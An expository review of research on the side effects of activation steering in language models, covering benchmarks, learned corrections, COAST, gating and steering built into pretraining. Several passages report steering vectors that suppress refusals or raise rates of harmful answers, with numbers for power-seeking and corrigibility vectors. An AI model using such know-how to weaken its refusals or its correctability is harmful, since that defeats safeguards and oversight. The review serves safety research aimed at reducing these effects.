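A change in how many examples a model gives is usually harmless, but a change in how readily it flatters users may not be. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark whose latest version appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, used 18 datasets to measure side effects across nine areas related to safety. It applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to reduce hallucination, reduce social bias and, as a test of robustness, suppress refusals.

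They call the side effects "entanglement" and measure them as the root mean square of the changes on all the other datasets. If three scores change by 0, +2 and −10 percentage points, entanglement is about 5.9 points. Squaring the changes makes improvements and losses count alike, so entanglement measures how much a model changed but not whether it got worse.

Social behaviours, such as flattery and encouraging users to keep chatting, were the most vulnerable, with losses of up to 76%. Moral judgments and political views also shifted a lot, whereas reasoning changed by less than 2% on average. The direction of the change often depended on the model. Steering against hallucination moved political views by as much as 28% to the left in one case and 25% to the right in another. Suppressing refusals made Llama much more biased and worse at moral judgments, but barely affected Qwen in either respect.

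Two methods with the same goal could also have different side effects on the same model. Ong and colleagues' results fit with this, because safety behaviours had a different place in the overall pattern in the Gemma models than in Qwen. A developer therefore can't assume a vector is safe just because a similar one was safe on another model.

Siu and colleagues hypothesize that overlapping features could explain these results. They limited replies to 64 tokens and didn't let the models reason first, so the effects on longer answers could differ. In the standard tests, they rejected any edit that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled. Applying the edit only to prompts that resembled the intended kind brought the side effects back down in most cases but didn't eliminate them.

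### Does steering act like random noise?

Wolf and colleagues' bound on lost accuracy assumes that steering adds random noise to the scores of possible answers to unrelated questions. In their discussion, they extend this idea to behaviours, describing steering one as adding random noise to the others. Ong and colleagues' results contradict the broader claim. If side effects were random, the real matrices should resemble versions with their cells shuffled, which have 23 to 26 independent patterns of comparable size, but the real ones have about five.

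Random vectors also behave differently from steering vectors. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) took steering vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment, and added random directions at right angles to each. The steered trait changed by a negligible 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. This fits the tiny effect of random vectors in Ong and colleagues' check, but it doesn't show whether the added directions affected anything besides the steered trait.

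The narrower assumption, about answers to factual questions, may still be a good approximation. Suppose a steering vector always raises the score of answer A on a multiple-choice test. This change is systematic, but it helps when A is correct and hurts when it isn't, so across many questions it looks like noise. Wolf and colleagues' check combined the changes from many questions, so it can't distinguish this kind of systematic change from randomness.

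Even the effect on accuracy seems to depend on an edit's direction as well as its size. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* criticises existing methods for treating shifts in all directions as equally harmful. Its own measure of damage, which accounts for direction, had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks for Qwen2.5-14B. This is only moderate evidence that direction matters, because a measure that grew only with intervention strength might also correlate strongly with accuracy.

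Ong and colleagues' method would also miss much of the damage that Wolf and colleagues describe, because a general loss of ability occurs whether the steering strength is positive or negative. If a score falls by 0.3 in both directions, the fitted line is flat and the matrix cell is zero. The matrix therefore mainly captures effects that reverse when the steering reverses.

Lowering the steering strength should reduce the loss of accuracy faster than it reduces unwanted changes in behaviour. Most of the effects in the matrix were roughly proportional to the strength, so halving it would roughly halve them, along with the intended effect. If the loss of accuracy is quadratic, as Wolf and colleagues' theory predicts, it would fall to about a quarter. Weaker steering is therefore a good way to protect a model's knowledge, but it does little to improve the ratio of intended to unwanted changes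 in behaviour.

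## Can side effects be removed without losing the intended effect?

Researchers can remove much of a known side effect with little loss of the intended effect, but no method so far protects all of a model's other behavior. In the clearest success, a learned correction stopped steering vectors from making models answer harmful requests more often, but the models still lost about as much performance in mathematics. Steering only the inputs that need it protects more of that other behavior, but doesn't reduce side effects on the inputs that are steered.

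Weaker steering also reduces side effects, so a method improves the whole trade-off curve only if it causes fewer side effects for the same intended effect.

### Subtracting a harmful component

Steering vectors for apparently harmless behaviours can weaken a model's refusals. Subtracting the model's known refusal direction from the vector helps only a little, much as orthogonal trait vectors did little to stop personality traits from interfering. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, learned which direction to subtract instead. If v is the steering vector and r is the learned direction, with length 1, the cleaned vector is

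v* = v − (r · v)r, rescaled to the length of v

They find r by gradient descent, using three losses:

- The safety loss measures how much less likely refusal words such as "cannot" become on harmful requests, compared with the unsteered model.
- The effect loss measures how far the model's predictions move from those under the original vector, on prompts that bring out the target behaviour.
- The false-refusal loss measures how much more likely refusal words become on harmless requests, compared with the unsteered model.

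The aim is to make the safety loss as small as possible while keeping the other two within set limits, εₑ and ε_f. To do this, the method minimises

safety loss + λₑ × (effect loss − εₑ) + λ_f × (false-refusal loss − ε_f)

The weights λₑ and λ_f are penalties that adjust themselves during training. After each step, the penalty for the effect becomes

λₑ ← max(0, λₑ + η × (effect loss − εₑ))

where η is a step size. The penalty grows while the effect loss is over its limit and shrinks once it is back under. The penalty for false refusals works the same way, with a limit of zero. A researcher therefore chooses how much of the effect to give up, and doesn't have to guess how to weight the three losses.

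Li and Kasneci tested this on vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, averaged over the three behaviours and several wordings of the requests.

| Setting | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
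| Known refusal direction subtracted | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned direction subtracted | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

The cleaned vectors kept most of the intended effect, and sometimes strengthened it. On average they produced 105% of the original shift in behaviour on Qwen2.5-7B, 113% on Llama and 88% on Qwen2.5-14B. The method also worked on a vector for shorter replies, which has little to do with refusal. On Qwen2.5-7B, the original vector raised the rate of harmful answers 8.0 points above the unsteered level. After cleaning, the rate was 12.3 points below that level, and replies were as short as with the original vector.

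It is less clear that the method removes a harmful component, which is how Li and Kasneci describe it. Because of the rescaling, it can turn v into any vector of the same length that is less than 90 degrees away. For example, let v be (1, 0) and r be (0.6, −0.8). Subtracting 0.6r leaves (0.64, 0.48), which rescales to (0.8, 0.6). The second coordinate was 0 in v, so the subtraction has added a component that v did not have. If that coordinate encodes refusal, the new vector steers towards refusing.

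The results for Qwen2.5-7B suggest that something like this happened. Removing only the harmful part of the vector should have brought the rate back to about 24.5%, but it fell to 15.7%. The safety loss encourages this because it keeps falling as refusals become more likely than in the unsteered model. Most developers would welcome the lower rate, but it still counts as a side effect when measuring selectivity. The original vector raised the rate by 10.5 points, and the cleaned one lowered it by 8.8.

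### What the learned correction leaves unprotected

The method still has a trade-off, which Li and Kasneci measured by varying the effect limit for power-seeking on Qwen2.5-14B. All figures are changes from the unsteered model, and the behaviour score runs from 0 to 10.

| Vector | Change in harmful answers (points) | Shift in power-seeking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | +9.85 | 1.64 |
| Cleaned, limit 0.001 | −2.74 | 1.52 |
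| Cleaned, limit 0.005 | −3.36 | 0.98 |
| Cleaned, limit 0.01 | −4.00 | 0.65 |

With the tightest limit, the rate of harmful answers was 12.6 points lower than with the original vector, and the behaviour shift was only 0.12 smaller. Loosening the limit from 0.001 to 0.01 lowered the rate by only another 1.3 points but cut the shift from 1.52 to 0.65.

The cleaned vector improves the trade-off for this one side effect, at least at a strength of 1, where Li and Kasneci measured both the side effect and the intended effect. It also limited the side effect fairly well at a strength of 1.5, three times the strength used to train it on the two smaller models. The worst result at 1.5 came from the corrigibility vector on Llama. For one kind of harmful request, the cleaned version still produced 12.5 points more harmful answers than no steering, compared with 47.2 points more for the original vector.

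Nothing suggests that the method protects properties outside its objective. In one test on Llama, Li and Kasneci removed the false-refusal limit, and false refusals rose by 13 points. When they also removed the effect limit, false refusals rose by 50 points and the behaviour score fell well below its unsteered level.

Cleaning also mostly failed to restore general abilities. The corrigibility vector lowered Llama's accuracy on school mathematics problems by 6.8 points, and the cleaned version lowered it by 6.7. For the self-awareness vector, the drop grew from 5.9 to 7.2 points. This follows from the design, because the effect loss trains the cleaned vector to match the original *steered* predictions on the prompts used for that loss, including any side effects.

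One could add a limit for mathematics and for every other property that matters, but each would need its own data and make the others harder to satisfy. The present version already needs about 3,700 prompts and 90 minutes on a high-end graphics processor for each vector on the smaller models. Li and Kasneci tried a shortcut that worked only partly. They averaged the directions they had learned for the three behaviours and subtracted the result from a vector for sycophancy. This reduced the rise in harmful answers from 10.6 points to 4.7, whereas a direction learned specifically for that vector brought the rate 5.5 points below the unsteered level.

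### Choosing the least damaging edit

*COAST*, the method in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, fixes how strongly the edited hidden state must point in the target direction, then searches for the edit that disturbs everything else least. It doesn't require a list of properties to protect.

Let h be the original hidden state, x the edited one and d the target direction, all scaled to length 1. The edit must satisfy d · x = a, where a is the required cosine with the target. Many states meet this condition, and in three dimensions they form a circle, like a line of latitude on a globe.

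To choose among them, suppose another property has direction f. The edit changes that property by f · (x − h). Squaring this change and averaging it over all the other properties gives

damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h), where Σ is the average of f fᵀ

Nobody has a full list of the directions f, so the researchers estimate Σ by averaging h hᵀ over 100,000 tokens of web text, where h is the model's hidden state at each token. A hidden state is roughly a sum of the features active in it, so this average gives more weight to common or strong features and accounts for features that tend to occur together.

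If Σ weighted all directions equally, the best edit would be the shortest one, an older method called Slerp that rotates h straight towards d until it reaches the required cosine. COAST differs from Slerp only when Σ weights some directions more than others.

For example, suppose h is (0, 0.6, 0.8) and the edit must set the first coordinate, the target, to 0.6. Slerp gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64), which shrinks both of the other coordinates by 20%. If the second coordinate has a weight of 1 in Σ and the third a weight of 0.1, the best edit is about (0.6, 0.575, 0.556), which nearly preserves the second coordinate but shrinks the third more. The target coordinate changes equally in both edits, but the damage to the other two falls from 0.017 with slerp to 0.007 with the best edit.

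COAST starts from the Slerp result and moves along the line of latitude in the direction that reduces the damage fastest. Following this path continuously provably leads to the best possible edit. In practice, COAST takes a single step, which makes text generation 0.9% to 4.0% slower than without steering.

### Does COAST beat a simple rotation?

The researchers steered four models towards answering harmful requests and measured accuracy on six benchmarks of 100 questions each. At the same rate of harmful answers, COAST had up to 20% higher accuracy than adding a steering vector. Its advantage over Slerp was much smaller. The table gives averages over the full range of steering strengths.

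| Model | Steering success, Slerp | Steering success, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

COAST improves the curve compared with plain addition, but there is little evidence that it improves on Slerp, because accuracy differences of 0.3 points are probably noise with so few questions. COAST and Slerp differ only in the weighting by Σ.

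Most of the gain over plain addition must come from what COAST and Slerp share. Both preserve the length of the hidden state. Unlike plain addition, they also scaled the required cosine by how strongly each state already pointed along d. A state with a cosine of 0.3 could end up anywhere between 0.3 and −0.3, while a state with a cosine of 0.01 hardly moved, so this scaling leaves unrelated tokens almost unchanged.

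The weighting may add so little because the method takes only a single step. In the three-dimensional example, one step of the size the researchers used closes about two-thirds of the gap between Slerp's damage and the minimum. But real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and the researchers scale Σ so that its largest weight is 1. Most of the other weights are probably tiny, so a single step would barely move the state along those directions. The researchers suspect the step size is why Slerp did slightly better in some cases. Their appendix describes a slower method that finds the exact minimum, and comparing it with Slerp would show whether the weighting is worth using.

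COAST protects properties that nobody named, but only in proportion to how strongly they appear in the reference text. This could be a serious weakness for safety. Refusals of dangerous requests are rare in web text, so Σ may give little weight to disturbing the directions behind them. COAST can also use other reference text or put extra weight on chosen features. A developer could include examples of refusals, but that again requires naming what to protect.

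### Steering only some of the tokens

Prompting changes hidden states a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, as Heyman and Vandeputte found, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes every token equally. The learned gate in their PSR methods gives each token its own strength:

h′ = h + α × g(h) × z, where g(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

Here z is the steering vector, and w and b are learned along with it. If w · h + b is 2 at one token and −1 at another, steering adds 2αz at the first token and nothing at the second.

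To isolate the effect of the gate, Heyman and Vandeputte also trained vectors without a gate to imitate prompting. They compared the gated and ungated vectors on the same three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination). The table shows the trait scores, out of 100, at a coherence of 80.

| Edit | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One layer, constant strength | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
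| One layer, gated | 91.1 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| All layers, constant strength | 98.9 | 98.9 | 96.1 |
| All layers, gated | 98.6 | 99.2 | 96.8 |

The gate improved single-layer steering by 10 to 12 points, and by 9 to 25 points at the higher coherence that prompting achieved. With edits in all layers, the gate made almost no difference at a coherence of 80. Scores there were close to the maximum, but the gate didn't help consistently at the higher coherence either, where it raised the score by 5 points on one model, lowered it by 3 on another and didn't change it on the third.

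Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that a model steered in every layer can move the effect to the right tokens by itself. Their measurements support this, since constant steering in all layers produced hidden states quite close to those from prompting, even though the individual steering changes were not in the right places.

This gate controls where steering applies within a reply, but it is unlikely to switch off for a whole request. Its training examples were all replies that successfully showed the trait, so it had no unrelated requests to learn from. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the gated all-layer version still had larger side effects than prompting, so the gate evidently doesn't prevent every side effect that coherence scores miss.

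### Steering only some of the requests

Conditional steering checks whether an input needs the edit. *GAPS* (2026) describes two earlier versions. CAST (Lee and colleagues, 2025), which shares its name with Li and Kasneci's different method, switches steering on when the hidden state points far enough along a "condition" direction, such as one for harmful requests. DSAS instead scales the steering strength continuously, using a probe that detects the unwanted behaviour. The new method in *GAPS* checks each coordinate of the hidden state separately and edits it only if its value fits the unwanted concept better than the wanted one.

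Suppose a gate switches steering on for a share t of the inputs that need it and a share f of those that don't. If steering works equally well on all inputs, the gate keeps a share t of the intended effect and a share f of the damage to other inputs.

In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) tried this on Llama 2 7B with a vector for refusing harmful requests. A simple probe flagged 67% of the prompts in their safety test and 20% of the ordinary questions. By the formula, gating with this probe keeps 67% of the effect and 20% of the damage. Reducing the strength by a third would also keep about 67% of the effect, but 45% of the damage if damage grows with the square of the strength, so the gate improves the curve. A separate safety model, Llama Guard 2, flagged 70% of the test prompts and none of the ordinary questions, but it roughly doubled the number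 of parameters in the system.

With either classifier, the model was slightly less resistant to harmful requests than when steering was always on, but much better at ordinary conversation.

A gate that can't tell where steering helps from where it does harm reduces the intended effect as much as the damage. If it leaves steering on 67% of the time, for example, it keeps about 67% of each. *VERS* (2026) shows that this is a real risk. It steered a reasoning model to doubt itself less, which saves tokens, and used a probe to turn steering off when the doubt might be useful. As a control, it also turned steering off at random, about equally often. The probe did worse than the random control on both accuracy (86.75% compared with 87.75%) and tokens saved (20.1% compared with 29.5%).

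The probe found some useful doubt, since the model kept twice as many productive episodes per answer as with random skipping. But each time the gate opened, a whole run of doubt could continue, and most of it was redundant. A comparison with random skipping is easy to run, and without one it is hard to know whether a gate helps by steering at the right times or just by steering less.

Another approach is to switch steering off on unfamiliar inputs. The gate in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* measures how well the examples behind the steering vector cover a new prompt. It leaves the steering strength unchanged for well-covered prompts and lowers it steadily to zero as coverage gets worse. The paper also offers a simpler version as an add-on for other steering methods. Gating this way needs no examples of prompts that shouldn't be steered, but it won't steer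 a prompt that needs steering but looks unlike the examples behind the vector.

*IDEEA* (2026) adapts the edit's direction, rather than its strength, to the input. It keeps several directions for the same concept and can use the one closest to the current activation to preserve more of the original meaning.

Of all these strategies, switching steering off on inputs that don't need it gives the broadest protection. When the gate is closed, the model is identical to the original, so steering can't cause any side effects, including ones nobody anticipated. When it is open, an on-off gate doesn't prevent side effects. This approach suits a vector for refusing dangerous requests, which most conversations don't need, but it does little for a developer who wants every reply to be more concise without seeming less expert, because steering has to stay on for all of them.

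### Training the model to tolerate steering

Stickland and colleagues also tried changing the model so that steering would do less harm. Their method, KL-then-steer, trains the model on ordinary questions while adding random steering vectors to its hidden states. The loss is

average over v of KL(predictions of the model with v added, predictions of the original model without steering)

The model is trained to answer ordinary questions as if it were not being steered, by reducing the KL divergence (a measure of how far two sets of predictions differ) between its steered and unsteered predictions. The training vectors contrasted concepts such as crime and anger with concepts such as tennis and science, and were applied at random positive and negative strengths. Some training steps used no vector, to preserve the model's unsteered behavior.

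Taken to its limit, this training would teach the model to ignore every vector, making steering useless. Stickland and colleagues found that steering still worked on harmful requests, which they attribute to the training set containing almost only ordinary questions. In effect, the model learned to limit the vector's influence on ordinary questions while still responding to it on harmful requests. Consistent with this, the original model with Llama Guard 2 as a gate performed about as well as the trained model without one.

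The gains from the training were modest when steering was strong. On one safety test, the unsteered Llama 2 gave harmful answers 92% of the time. Steering at a strength of 0.75 lowered this to 74%, but it also lowered the model's score for ordinary conversation from 6.53 to 4.67 out of 10. After the training, the same strength again gave 74%, and the conversation score was 5.17, which recovered only about a quarter of the loss. At a strength of 0.5, the loss was much smaller and the training recovered most of it, raising the score from 6.05 to 6.43. The training improved the trade-off, but Stickland and colleagues say it did not remove it.

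Ordinary fine-tuning did better than either. When Stickland and colleagues trained the model directly on the data behind the steering vector, mixed with general conversations, the rate of harmful answers fell to 78% and the conversation score stayed at 6.43. They conclude that steering is a useful addition to fine-tuning, not a replacement for it. A steering vector is easier to swap or adjust, but training the model to tolerate the vector changes the weights, and avoiding that is one of steering's main attractions.

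The training protects many properties that nobody listed, because the loss covers the model's entire output on ordinary questions. It also helped when Stickland and colleagues steered the same trained model for a different purpose, reducing sycophancy. At the same steering strength, the trained model picked answers suggested by the user less often than the original model did, and got more questions right. But the method shares the main limitation of gates. A vector for politeness is supposed to change answers to ordinary questions, and the training teaches the model to resist those changes.

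### Building steering in from the start

More recent work adds a control channel during pretraining, when the model learns from large amounts of text. *Steerable by Design* introduces Mancelle-3B, a model that takes ordinary text along with a list of features that the next stretch of text should or shouldn't have. The list is drawn from 844 groups of sparse-autoencoder features. A separate network processes the list, and the part of the model that generates text can use that network's output but can't change it.

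An ordinary model has to guess such features from the text so far:

P(next word | text) = Σ P(next word | text, feature) × P(feature | text)

where the sum runs over the possible features. Suppose a slang word has a probability of 0.20 in forum posts and 0.01 in encyclopaedia articles. If the text so far looks 90% likely to be an encyclopaedia article, the word gets a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029. In Mancelle, a user can set the feature to "forum post", and the probability becomes 0.20.

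This could avoid the problem of unfamiliar hidden states, because Mancelle learned to write text for many different feature lists. However, an unusual or extreme combination of features could still be unfamiliar to it.

At the same scale and with roughly similar amounts of training, Mancelle expressed concepts more strongly than Pythia-2.8B did with prompting, LoRA or two kinds of steering vector. A difference-of-means vector came close only at strengths where text quality had collapsed. The researchers also trained a 400-million-parameter version with a control channel and an ordinary model of about the same size on the same data. The version with the control channel again had the better trade-off between concept strength and text quality.

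Mancelle compares less favourably with prompting. Prompting Pythia produced stronger steering than Mancelle once Pythia had extra training in following steering instructions in its prompt. Prompting two much better-trained models of about 3 billion parameters produced steering comparable in strength to Mancelle's, and better replies overall.

Mancelle also scored slightly lower than Pythia on most general benchmarks, including MMLU (35.0% compared with 38.6%). The researchers blame this on repeating their training data nearly ten times, which they did so that labelling the data with features would take only 5% to 10% of the computing budget. They estimate that labelling enough text to avoid repeats would take about half as much computing as the pretraining itself.

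These results also do not establish how selective the control channel is. The steering tests scored replies only for the concept, relevance and fluency, and the general benchmarks measured the model's capabilities without measuring what it loses under steering. Setting one feature could still introduce others that usually occur with it in the training text.
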